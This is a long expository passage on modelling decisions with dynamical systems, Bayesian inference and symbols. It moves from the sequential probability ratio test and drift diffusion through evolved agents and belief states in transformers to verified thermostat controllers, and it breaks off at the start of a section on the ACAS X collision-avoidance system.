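Suppose a coin lands on one side 60 per cent of the time, but we do not know which side. A head is 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as probable if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A head therefore adds 0.405 to the natural log of the odds, and a tail subtracts the same amount.

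If we start from even odds and want to be 95 per cent sure, we need odds of 19 to 1, whose logarithm is 2.94. That takes 7.3 steps of 0.405, so we stop when one side is ahead by 8. We could stop after eight heads in a row or after 22 heads and 14 tails, because only the difference between heads and tails matters.

This procedure is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. With our coin, the test picks the wrong side 3.8 per cent of the time and takes 37 tosses on average. A test with a fixed number of tosses would need nearly 80 to be as accurate, because it continues even when the early results are clear.

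### The same test in continuous time

Psychologists often study quick choices with a screen of moving dots. Some of the dots move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the viewer has to report the common direction. Here the evidence arrives continuously. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), explain that if observations come more and more often, and each carries less and less evidence, the coin-tossing test turns into the *drift-diffusion* equation

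dx = A dt + c dW.

The accumulated evidence x starts at 0. In each short time dt it moves by A dt on average, where the *drift* A is positive if one answer is correct and negative if the other is. The term c dW is random noise, which over a time t adds an amount with mean 0 and standard deviation c√t. The viewer gives one answer when x reaches a threshold z and the other when it reaches −z. For a positive drift A,

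error rate = 1/(1 + e^(2Az/c²)) and average decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. We can test these formulas on the coin, whose surplus grows by an average of 0.2 per toss, with a variance of 0.96.

| Surplus needed to stop | Errors, coin | Errors, diffusion formula | Average tosses, coin | Average tosses, diffusion formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.5% | 15.9% | 13.4 | 13.6 |
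| 8 | 3.8% | 3.4% | 37.0 | 37.2 |
| 12 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 59.1 | 59.2 |

The small differences arise because the coin's surplus moves in whole steps. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and more accurate.

The variable x is the state of a dynamical system, and it also represents a degree of belief, since the log odds between the two answers are 2Ax/c². This equivalence is a theorem, and one of its conditions is that the evidence is equally strong on every trial. Suppose that half the coins in a bag favour one side by 90 to 10 and the other half by only 55 to 45. A surplus of 8 heads after 8 tosses makes it 99.6 per cent probable that the coin favours heads. The same surplus after 200 tosses almost certainly comes from a weakly biased coin, so the probability that it favours heads is only 83 per cent. With such coins, a fixed threshold no longer corresponds to a fixed level of confidence.

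### Competing populations of nerve cells

Models of the brain often have two populations of nerve cells, one for each answer, instead of a single x. In the *mutual inhibition* model of Marius Usher and James McClelland, each population receives evidence (I₁ or I₂), loses activity through a leak of strength k, and suppresses the other with strength w. Bogacz and colleagues simplify it to

dy₁ = (−ky₁ − wy₂ + I₁)dt + c dW₁

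dy₂ = (−ky₂ − wy₁ + I₂)dt + c dW₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the equation for the difference D = y₁ − y₂:

dD = ((w − k)D + I₁ − I₂)dt + √2 c dW.

If w equals k, the term in D disappears, leaving a drift-diffusion equation with drift I₁ − I₂. The decision also depends on the sum y₁ + y₂, because the model answers when either population reaches a threshold. The sum settles towards (I₁ + I₂)/(k + w), faster and with less variation when k + w is large. In simulations by Bogacz and colleagues, error rates and decision times were almost identical to those of drift diffusion when k and w were both 100, but differed substantially when both were 1.

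They worked out similar conditions for other models:

| Model | How the evidence for the two answers interacts | When it reduces to drift diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual inhibition | Each population suppresses the other | Leak and inhibition are equal and strong |
| Pooled inhibition | Both populations excite a common pool, which suppresses both | Self-excitation cancels the leak, and the pool is strong and fast |
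| Feedforward inhibition | Each input suppresses the rival population | Suppression is exactly as strong as excitation |
| Race | No interaction | Never |

When viewers choose when to answer, a race between independent populations takes longer than the ideal test to reach the same accuracy. The race does as well as the ideal test if the experimenter sets when they answer, because the viewer then only has to compare the two totals.

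All these reductions apply to linear versions of the models. Xiao-Jing Wang's original pooled model simulated individual nerve cells, and Bogacz and colleagues assumed that average activities could replace them. Holmes and Cohen, in *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents*, also describe drift diffusion as a special case of leaky competing accumulators.

### Where attractors and the ideal test part company

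If the leak is stronger than the inhibition, D has an attractor at (I₁ − I₂)/(k − w), and old evidence fades. When k exceeds w by 3 per second, evidence from half a second ago counts 22 per cent as much as evidence arriving now. If the inhibition is stronger by the same amount, the resting point is unstable and early evidence dominates. Evidence arriving half a second after the start then counts 22 per cent as much as the first evidence.

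The ideal test weights all evidence equally, so both kinds of imbalance reduce accuracy. When the experimenter decides when the viewer answers, the two kinds produce the same error rate if they are the same size, because their weights are mirror images in time. With drift and noise values that fitted one participant in an earlier experiment, the error rate levels off as viewing time increases, at 3.7 per cent for an imbalance of 3 and 10.3 per cent for an imbalance of 6. The balanced network's error rate falls to 0.1 per cent after two seconds and keeps falling.

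A leak can still be useful. Bogacz and colleagues found in a simulation that if x starts each trial at a random value instead of 0, a network in which the effect of the starting point fades makes fewer errors on a short trial than one with perfect memory.

### What the data on speed and accuracy support

In their own experiment, Bogacz and colleagues had 20 adults judge moving dots for one cent per correct answer. The difficulty stayed the same, but the pause before the next trial was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, and in a fourth condition each error added 1.5 seconds to a 0.5-second pause. They let the threshold differ between conditions and kept every other parameter constant for each person. For a typical participant the fitted threshold rose from 0.16 to 0.19 to 0.22 as the pause lengthened, and to 0.26 with the penalty. This is sensible for someone trying to earn as much as possible per minute,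 because when trials follow each other quickly, an error wastes little time and answering fast earns more.

The model had nine adjustable parameters for each person and had to match 44 figures: the error rate and ten points on the distributions of response times in each of the four conditions. It fitted the typical participant well, including the long tail of slow responses. This participant's errors were faster than correct answers when the threshold was low and slower when it was high. The plain drift-diffusion equation could not reproduce both patterns unless the drift and the starting point varied from trial to trial. Errors are slow when they come mainly from trials with weak drift, and fast when x starts near the wrong threshold.

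Recordings from monkeys doing the dots task also support accumulation to a threshold. In a brain area that helps control gaze, the cells for both directions become more active, and the time at which their firing reaches a fixed level predicts the response. But most competing models also include accumulation to a threshold, so the recordings do not show that the leak and the inhibition are in balance.

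People also rarely reach perfect accuracy, even with unlimited time. The plain equation implies that they should with a high enough threshold, but a varying drift, an imbalance or an upper limit on x would each explain why they do not. Bogacz and colleagues suggest a sharper test, which compares accuracy when the experimenter sets a long viewing time with accuracy when viewers answer in their own time and try hard to be right. A balanced network should be about equally accurate in both conditions, while a leaky one should be more accurate when viewers choose their own time.

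### An agent that compares two falling objects

Beer studies simulated agents with very small nervous systems, which he calls "minimally cognitive". *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* uses dynamical systems theory to analyse one that caught circles and avoided diamonds. A task Beer later studied with Williams requires memory. Two objects of different sizes fall towards the agent one after the other, and it must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* calls this a relational judgement, because the agent may have to catch an object on one trial and avoid the same object on the next.

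The agent's body moves left and right and has sensors on its surface. These feed three simulated nerve cells, which drive two motor units, and differential equations govern the network's activity. A genetic algorithm, rather than a designer, produced the strategy by scoring many agents on the task, copying the better ones with random changes, and repeating the process. Every run ended with different parameters. While the first object fell, some agents stayed still and stored its size in their nerve cells. Others moved, so that their position also helped to store the size. The agent that Beer and Williams analyse in most detail stayed still.

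### Freezing the input

As the second object falls, the agent's sensory input changes continuously, so its network never has time to settle. Beer and Williams therefore used the quasistatic approximation, which holds the input fixed, just as the engine speed is held fixed to calculate the governor's arm angle. They mapped the attractors for the input at one moment after another and followed the agent's actual state across the changing maps.

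The equation dx/dt = ax − x³ shows how this works. Let a rise steadily from −1 to 1 over two seconds and then stay at 1, and start one system at x = 0.1 and another at x = −0.1. At first the frozen map has a single attractor at 0, and both systems approach it. When a passes 0, the attractor splits in two, and after two seconds the map has attractors at 1 and −1. The systems are then back at about 0.1 and −0.1, far from either attractor, and take about three more seconds to come within 0.1 of 1 and −1. The frozen map shows which way each system is moving but not where it is. A small difference in starting state, left by some earlier event, determines which attractor each system approaches.

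The agent's network behaves similarly. Once the first object has gone, the states produced by different sizes of that object form a curve in the space of the three nerve cells' activities. As the second object falls, differences in its size spread this curve into a sheet. At first every path heads for a single attractor. Then a bifurcation produces two attractors, one leading to a catch and the other to avoidance, and splits the sheet in two. Beer said in a Convergent Science Network podcast interview that all the agents showed this pattern, although their parameters differed.

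### What information theory added

Beer and Williams also measured *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; N) = H(S) − H(S | N).

H is entropy, S is the size of the first object, and N is the activity of a nerve cell. If eight sizes are equally common, H(S) is 3 bits. If a cell is active for the four largest sizes and silent for the four smallest, knowing its activity leaves four possible sizes, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the cell carries 1 bit of information about S. These probabilities are frequencies over many trials, not degrees of belief.

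By calculating this at each moment for each cell, Beer and Williams traced how information about the first object entered the network and where the network kept it after the object had gone. In the podcast, Beer said that the dynamical analysis alone had not made it obvious which combinations of cells mattered at a given time. The information analysis does not include the concept of a bifurcation, and it did not show the importance of the jumps in sensory input.

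The two accounts agree on when the decision happens. One cell's information about the relative size of the objects is greatest while the paths to catching and avoiding are furthest apart. But neither account is a summary of the other. The bifurcation explains how the network's path leads to a decision on a single trial, while mutual information is calculated across trials and identifies the part of the network that distinguishes them. If the experimenter always showed a first object of the same size, the information about its size would be zero, although the agent and its equations would be unchanged.

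In 2007 Beer, working with Phattanasri and Chiel, had found a closer match between two descriptions. Their agent had three nerve cells and had to open its mouth for edible food and close it for inedible food. A smell indicated which kind was coming, but the meanings of the two smells were sometimes reversed. The researchers recorded the network's state at the end of each smell and each reward or penalty, and the states fell into clusters. Treating each cluster as one discrete state gave a *finite state machine*, a list of states with rules for moving between them. The machine had one cycle for each pairing of smells with foods, and it switched cycles after a mistake. The researchers stressed that it summarised the network's normal behaviour and was not equivalent to the network's dynamics.

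### When a machine can be read as a Bayesian reasoner

Drift diffusion has a Bayesian reading because its designers derived it from a statistical test. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a general condition for reading a machine this way, even if it has no such history. An observer chooses a model of some hidden fact and assigns each state of the machine a probability distribution over that fact. The reading is *consistent* if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

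One of their examples stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input, like our surplus of heads. If we assume that the coin favours one side by 60 to 40, a surplus of 3 means a probability of 0.77 that it favours heads. If we assume 70 to 30, the same surplus means 0.93. Both readings are consistent, and the counter's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. The beliefs we attribute to the counter can also be wrong. If heads and tails alternate, the counter stays near even odds for ever, and none of its states represents the alternation.

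This freedom raises the worry that Bayesian readings are too easy to construct. Consider a leaky counter that shrinks its total to 40 per cent before each toss, then adds 1 for a head and subtracts 1 for a tail. After a head and then a tail the total is −0.6, and after a tail and then a head it is 0.6. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in both cases, so we cannot consistently read a higher total as more confidence in heads. A contrived reading is consistent, but it leaves all the reasoning to an observer, who recovers the whole sequence from the exact total and works out the correct posterior from it. The observer can do this because the sign of the total always shows the last toss, and undoing that toss shows the one before.

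Virgo and colleagues also show that a machine with finitely many states has a non-trivial reading of this kind only if some inputs make some changes of state impossible. Noise that makes every change possible therefore rules out contrived readings, but it also rules out exact readings of noisy devices that approximate Bayes' rule well. Virgo and colleagues expect that researchers could define a similar condition for approximate reasoning.

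In their later work on regulators, Virgo and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that although the observer chooses the reading, the patterns that make it possible are real properties of the system. These patterns rule out some readings but do not select one. The 2021 paper suggests looking outside the machine, at what its designer intended or what evolution selected for. Beer and Williams's agent has such a history. The genetic algorithm rewarded comparing sizes, which is a reason to describe the agent's nerve cells as storing the size of the first object rather than some other quantity that happens to vary with it. Training gives a similar reason for choosing a reading of an artificial neural network, and researchers can also check whether that reading matches the network's internal states.

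## Trained neural networks: vectors, belief states and symbols

Developers train language models to assign good probabilities to what comes next in a text, which is a reason to look for Bayesian reasoning inside them. A language model is a neural network, a series of operations on lists of numbers called *vectors*. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most language models are *transformers*, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vectors, and the running total at each position is called the *residual stream*. Finally, the network converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token.

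Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. We used the same score earlier for Bayesian forecasters.

All three mathematical languages are therefore plausible ways to describe these machines, which operate on vectors, are trained on a probabilistic objective, and read and write symbols. But the operations describe only what the network is, and the objective describes only what its developers trained it to do, so experiments are needed to find out which description best predicts its behaviour.

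### A belief that moves

A *hidden Markov process* is like the POMDP in the food-truck model, but without actions or rewards. A hidden state changes at random, and each state emits visible symbols with its own probabilities. Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, and the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0.

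An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 1 should raise the probability of A to 0.8 by Bayes' rule. The state may then switch, so the probability that A comes next is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In general, if b is the belief that the next symbol will come from A, a 1 changes it to

b′ = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8b/(0.2 + 0.6b).

The fraction is Bayes' rule, and the rest allows for a switch. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also uses the belief about the state about to emit, because a network has the same information when it predicts.

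| Symbols so far | Belief that A comes next | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0, 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The belief changes like the state of a dynamical system that takes the symbols as input. A long run of 1s moves it towards an attractor at 0.872, and each further 1 shrinks the remaining distance to about a quarter of what it was. A run of 0s moves it towards 0.128. Unlike in tosses of a single coin, the order of the symbols matters, because the hidden state may have changed since the earlier symbols.

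### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process with three hidden states, each of which favours one of three symbols. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale.

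They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, without giving it the hidden states. They then ran it on every possible input and calculated the correct belief for each one. They used linear regression to look for weighted sums of the 64 numbers in the final residual stream that would reproduce these beliefs. The regression found a flat plane in which the activations formed the predicted fractal. When they shuffled the data so that activations no longer matched the right beliefs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the rest.

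A second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. A network that merged such states would predict later symbols worse. Distances between the transformer's activations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31), where R² is the share of variation that a linear fit explains. All of this information was present only in the layers taken together.

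These processes had only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues also noted that they had located the beliefs in the network but had not shown that it computed them by anything like Bayes' rule.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates a belief one observation at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in its input in parallel. In its *attention* operation, each position adds up separate contributions from earlier positions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the best such sum and finds it in trained transformers.

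In the two-state process, adding up the separate effects of each symbol does not give the correct belief. A 1 raises the belief in A by 0.24 if it is the latest symbol and by 0.192 if it came one step earlier, because a symbol's influence shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each step. Starting from 0.5, the sum after two 1s is 0.93, but the correct belief is 0.84. After three 1s the sum is 1.09, which is too large to be a probability. In the trained networks, attention produced a distorted fractal from sums like these, with weights that shrank exponentially with distance. The rest of the layer then reshaped it into something close to the correct beliefs.

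Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on the three-state process for 10 million steps each, and the error in the reconstructed beliefs kept falling. In a single run of 100 million steps, the error later rose and then seemed to level off. A finite transformer cannot express the exact posterior, so it may settle on a nearby representation that it can.

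### Does the network use the belief?

Finding a belief in a network's activations does not show that later operations depend on it. To test whether they do, a researcher can change the activations to encode a different belief and check whether the network's predictions change to match. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran this test in *Pretty Linear Liars* on the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. Ordinary regression recovered the triangle almost perfectly, but moving the activations along the directions it had found barely changed the predictions.

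This happens because the regression weight on a direction is its covariance with the target belief divided by its variance. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can therefore get a huge weight even if its covariance with the belief is tiny. One such direction accounted for over 90 per cent of the total squared weight.

Emneby and colleagues then penalized large weights in the regression. The new regression reconstructed the beliefs with about 40 times the squared error, and its triangle was visibly distorted. But changing the activations along its directions changed the predictions mostly as Bayes' rule requires, with about a hundredth of the earlier error. So the network does rely on something close to a belief state, although the more accurate reconstruction of that state came from directions the network does not use.

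### From toy processes to language models

Real text depends on many hidden quantities at once, such as the topic, the speaker and the grammar of the sentence so far. Five hidden processes with three-dimensional states have 3⁵ = 243 joint combinations, so a joint belief needs 242 independent numbers, while five separate beliefs need only ten. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on symbols that each combined the outputs of five processes. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, close to the prediction for separate beliefs. When they added noise that made separate beliefs inaccurate, the networks still represented the beliefs separately early in training, and only later used more dimensions to predict better. A Bayesian network also uses independence to reduce the numbers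 it needs, but these transformers learned to do so without being given a diagram of the dependencies.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested 12 ordinary language models (0.6 to 8 billion weights) on sequences from 75 hidden Markov processes, without training them further. As the sequences grew to about 4,000 symbols, the models' predictions approached those of an ideal Bayesian who knew the true probabilities.

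Internally, the models seemed to use a different method. In the model examined most closely, a learned weighting of the last few symbols controlled predictions better than a belief carried forward from the start. When hidden states last a long time, a short window discards useful evidence. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a regression could recover the correct belief, but replacing the activations did not steer the predictions at all. Bayes' rule thus predicts the outputs of many of these models well without describing how they compute them, as Marr's separation of levels allows.

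The evidence is thinner for natural text, where nobody knows the true hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by having one language model write text while steering it, at every token, towards one of eight unrelated features. A hidden Markov process determined which feature was active. A regression on the activations of a small transformer trained only on this text identified the active feature 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer that knew the process and the writing model's probabilities. But a network trained on text in which the features changed in a different pattern reached 52 per cent on the same documents, so most of the accuracy came from recognising the features and only a little from knowing how they change.

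In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text, for groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of these groups, which seemed to track grammatical person, also gave a good result when Levinson used it to steer the text. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

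### Fixed points in recurrent networks

A *recurrent* network reads one symbol at a time and applies the same operation to its current state and the new symbol at every step. This makes it a dynamical system, and researchers can study it by looking for *fixed points*, states that the operation leaves unchanged.

Consider a network with a single unit whose state x changes by

x′ = tanh(2x + u),

where u is the input. Without input, it has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. A small deviation from 0 doubles at each step, so 0 is unstable. A small deviation from 0.96 or −0.96 shrinks to about a sixth, so both are attractors, and the network can store one bit. If it is at −0.96, an input of 1 for one step moves it to −0.72, from which it returns. An input of 3 moves it to 0.80, past the unstable point, and it goes on to 0.96.

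Finding the fixed points of a network with hundreds of units requires a numerical search. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak described a method that searches for states where the network changes least, then approximates the network near each one by a linear system. The approximation shows the directions in which small deviations grow or shrink. When they trained a network to remember three bits, it developed eight attractors, one for each combination. Between the attractors were unstable points. Deviations from these points grew in only a few directions, which led towards the attractors on either side. In 2019 Sussillo and other colleagues found a line of nearly fixed points in networks trained to judge whether reviews were favourable. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line and negative words pushed it the other way, much like the accumulation of evidence in the drift-diffusion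 model.

This analysis explains how a recurrent network stores information and makes decisions, which its training score and a list of its outputs do not explain. The analysis does not show whether the network's answers are right, and a person has to work out what each attractor represents.

It also does not transfer directly to transformers, which do not carry a fixed-size state from token to token by a single rule. A transformer can draw on all the earlier tokens at every step, and each layer performs a different operation. The language of attractors may still be useful. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes how a language model's activations move between attractor regions when the pattern of numbers in its input changes, but its results are limited to numerical inputs. Belief geometry depends less on the architecture. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*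 (2025) reports it in several kinds of network trained to predict the next token.

### Do language models update stated beliefs by Bayes' rule?

A language model can also answer questions about probability in words, but these answers may not match the beliefs implied by its next-token predictions. In a common test, researchers ask the model for a prior, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and a posterior. They then apply Bayes' rule to the first two answers and compare the result with the third.

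*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a series of experiments, originally run on people, with GPT-4o (released in 2024) and a Claude model. In one experiment, the models' posteriors were close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, although the deviations were statistically significant. In another, over 95 per cent of the likelihood ratios were infinite because the model gave the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior, so this is a weak test of updating.

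Broader tests are less favourable:

- Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, checked whether models' beliefs were consistent with each other and whether they matched a posterior calculated independently. Across different scenarios, the models generally violated Bayes' rule.
- Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave models evidence over several turns of a conversation. Better inference of a hidden quantity did not reliably lead to better predictions of the outcomes that depend on it.
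- In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged cases after hearing evidence from the prosecution or the defence. The posteriors of the large models correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones. Deviations remained even when the researchers told the models to follow Bayes' rule, although large models could imitate specified biases in updating quite accurately.

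These findings are compatible with the near-ideal predictions on hidden Markov sequences, where the training score directly rewards the correct probability. When a model writes "70 per cent" in a sentence, the same score rewards whatever a writer of such text would probably have put, and people often misjudge probabilities. Training on this score therefore gives some reason to expect good predictions of text, but much less reason to expect coherent statements about probability.

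### Do they compose symbols?

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that builds thoughts from symbols has this property by construction, but they argued that the neural networks of the time did not.

Researchers test for compositional generalization by leaving some combinations of familiar parts out of training. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a network learns to translate "jump twice after run" into RUN JUMP JUMP and "run and turn left" into RUN LTURN, and is then tested on "jump twice and turn left".

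In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks have largely met the challenge. About 67 per cent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Language models can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem. Networks also become more systematic when trained on many small tasks that each require recombining familiar parts. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that systematic behaviour no longer shows that a mind works by manipulating symbols.

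They also list failures in which misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone alter how a language model responds to a dangerous request, or unlikely combinations cause mistakes. They reply that people are unsystematic too. For example, both people and language models judge an argument's validity partly by how believable its conclusion is. Stronger models may make fewer such errors, but no finite test can show that composition is unlimited. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tests rules that combine one to five arithmetical operations and concedes that this does not establish unrestricted composition.

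Griffiths and colleagues propose to settle the old dispute between symbolic systems and neural networks with Marr's levels. Symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem that people and networks have to solve, and networks may better describe the procedure for solving it. They note that networks perform so well only after training on text, code and mathematics, all of which come from symbolic systems. They leave open whether networks succeed by implementing symbolic systems internally, and they call for research on networks' internal workings.

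*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) concerns how the vectors in neural networks can represent symbolic structure. Adding up a vector for each word cannot distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". But one can also give each grammatical role a vector, multiply every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, and add up the results. For example, if cats is (1, 0), dogs (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1), and we ignore the verb, then "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding only the word vectors gives (1, 1) for both.

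McCoy and colleagues trained networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. They replaced the vectors inside each network with vectors from a formula of this kind. For every combination of design and task, the rest of the network still produced the whole list correctly at least 97 per cent of the time on average. A formula that ignored the order of the letters did badly. They also found this structure in seven language models. Editing the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" could make a model behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

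This is stronger evidence for symbols than good performance alone, because it concerns the procedure and includes interventions. But the researchers had to propose the roles in advance, and they do not explain how a network produces its structured vectors. Newell and Simon's physical symbol system had both symbol structures and processes that operate on them, and these experiments provide much better evidence for the structures than for the processes. A formal rule would also apply in the same way to a misspelt or capitalised request once the system had recognised the words, so a purely symbolic description would not predict the failures that Griffiths and colleagues list.

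## Combining the languages: proving a thermostat safe

McCoy and colleagues described the same networks in vectors and in symbols. Engineers who build controllers often need to combine two languages in a single model. A thermostat's rule for the heater is discrete, while the room's temperature changes continuously, so a proof that a room starting between 18 and 20 degrees stays in that range has to use both languages.

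### Two modes and an invariant

A *hybrid automaton* has a finite set of modes, a differential equation for each mode, and conditions for staying in a mode or leaving it. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995), in *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, use a thermostat to introduce the idea. For the earlier room, which warms towards 25 degrees with the heater on and cools towards 5 with it off, the automaton is:

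| Mode | Hourly rate of change of T | May continue while | Switches when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 0.1(25 − T) | T ≤ 20 | T reaches 20 |
| Heater off | −0.1(T − 5) | T ≥ 18 | T reaches 18 |

The proof has four steps:

1. At the start, T is between 18 and 20 by assumption.
2. With the heater on and T in this range, the room warms by 0.5 to 0.7 degrees an hour. T therefore cannot fall below 18, and the mode ends at 20.
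3. With the heater off, the room cools by 1.3 to 1.5 degrees an hour. T cannot rise above 20, and the mode ends at 18.
4. A switch changes the mode but not the temperature.

Nothing the system can do takes T out of the range, so the claim holds after any number of switches. Such a claim is called an *invariant*. The proof depends only on the direction in which T changes and doesn't require solving the equations, so it also covers a draughtier room or a stronger heater, as long as the heater can still warm the room to 20.

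A safety proof can succeed because of a fault in the model. If a model switched infinitely often within a minute, time in the model would never get past that minute, so no later failure could occur in it. Here, the temperature takes at least 80 minutes to cross the two degrees between switches, so this cannot happen.

### Slow and noisy sensors

The automaton assumes that the thermostat detects 18 and 20 degrees the moment the room reaches them. If it instead reads its sensor every 15 minutes, the room can pass those limits between readings. If the heater is off and the room is just above 18 at one reading, the heater stays off and the room cools to 5 + 13e^(−0.025), or 17.68 degrees, by the next. If the heater is on and the room is just below 20, the room warms to 25 − 5e^(−0.025), or 20.12. The old claim is now false, but the range from 17.68 to 20.12 is an invariant.

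If a reading can also be wrong by up to half a degree, a room at 17.5 may look like one at 18, and the range widens to between 17.19 and 20.61. Errors that follow a bell curve have no upper limit, so the guarantee becomes a probability. With a standard deviation of an eighth of a degree, about one reading in 16,000 is wrong by more than half a degree. The thermostat takes 96 readings a day, so the chance that the room stays between 17.19 and 20.61 all day is at least 99.4 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error larger than half a degree in a year is about 89 per cent. One such error usually does no harm, but proving that would require calculating how errors and temperatures combine.

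### Differential dynamic logic

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University developed *differential dynamic logic* for writing such claims and proving them with a computer's help. Its typical formula, P → [α]Q, means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of α. Here α is a *hybrid program*, which can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. For the thermostat, with T′ for the rate of change of T, the formula is

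In differential dynamic logic, the thermostat's safety can be written as 18 ≤ T ≤ 20 → [({T′ = 0.1(25 − T) & T ≤ 20} ∪ {T′ = −0.1(T − 5) & T ≥ 18})*] 18 ≤ T ≤ 20. The first equation describes the temperature T while the heater is on, which is allowed only while T is at most 20. The second describes T while the heater is off, which is allowed only while T is at least 18. The formula means that if T starts between 18 and 20, it stays in that range however many times the thermostat runs either mode.

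Each equation may run only while the condition after its "&" holds, "∪" is a choice between the two modes, and the star allows any number of repetitions. The heater may switch at any moment, as long as it is off by the time the temperature rises to 20 and on by the time it falls to 18. A single proof therefore covers every thermostat that switches within these limits.

The *differential invariant* rule covers steps 2 and 3. To prove that a quantity f never becomes negative, it is enough to show that f starts at zero or above and that its rate of change is never negative while the equation runs. For the lower limit in the heating mode, f is T − 18, which grows by at least 0.5 an hour while T is at most 20. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (2019) explains why it is useful to avoid explicit solutions. They often contain exponentials, and adding these to the logic would remove a major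 advantage, which is that a computer can decide every remaining question of arithmetic. The 15-minute thermostat doesn't need exponentials either. A room at 18 cools by at most 1.3 degrees an hour, or 0.325 in a quarter of an hour, which gives a limit of 17.675 instead of 17.679.

The rules of the logic are sound. They are also complete relative to differential equations, as *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2015) notes, so every true formula about a hybrid program follows from facts about differential equations alone. Platzer's group implemented the rules in a prover called KeYmaera X. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the soundness of its proofs depends on fewer than 2,000 lines of code. But the prover relies on Mathematica or Z3 for arithmetic, so users have to trust that software too. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical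 Systems* (2012) lists uses of an earlier version of the prover on elevators, surgical robots and lane controllers for cars.

### ACAS X

ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed the one now on airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, it advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. Its advice comes from a Markov decision process, a probabilistic model like a POMDP except that the agent can see the state. The model assigns probabilities to each aircraft climbing, descending or turning. A computer used the model to calculate a table of scores that minimizes the probability of a near collision and, with lower priority, keeps alerts rare. A near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

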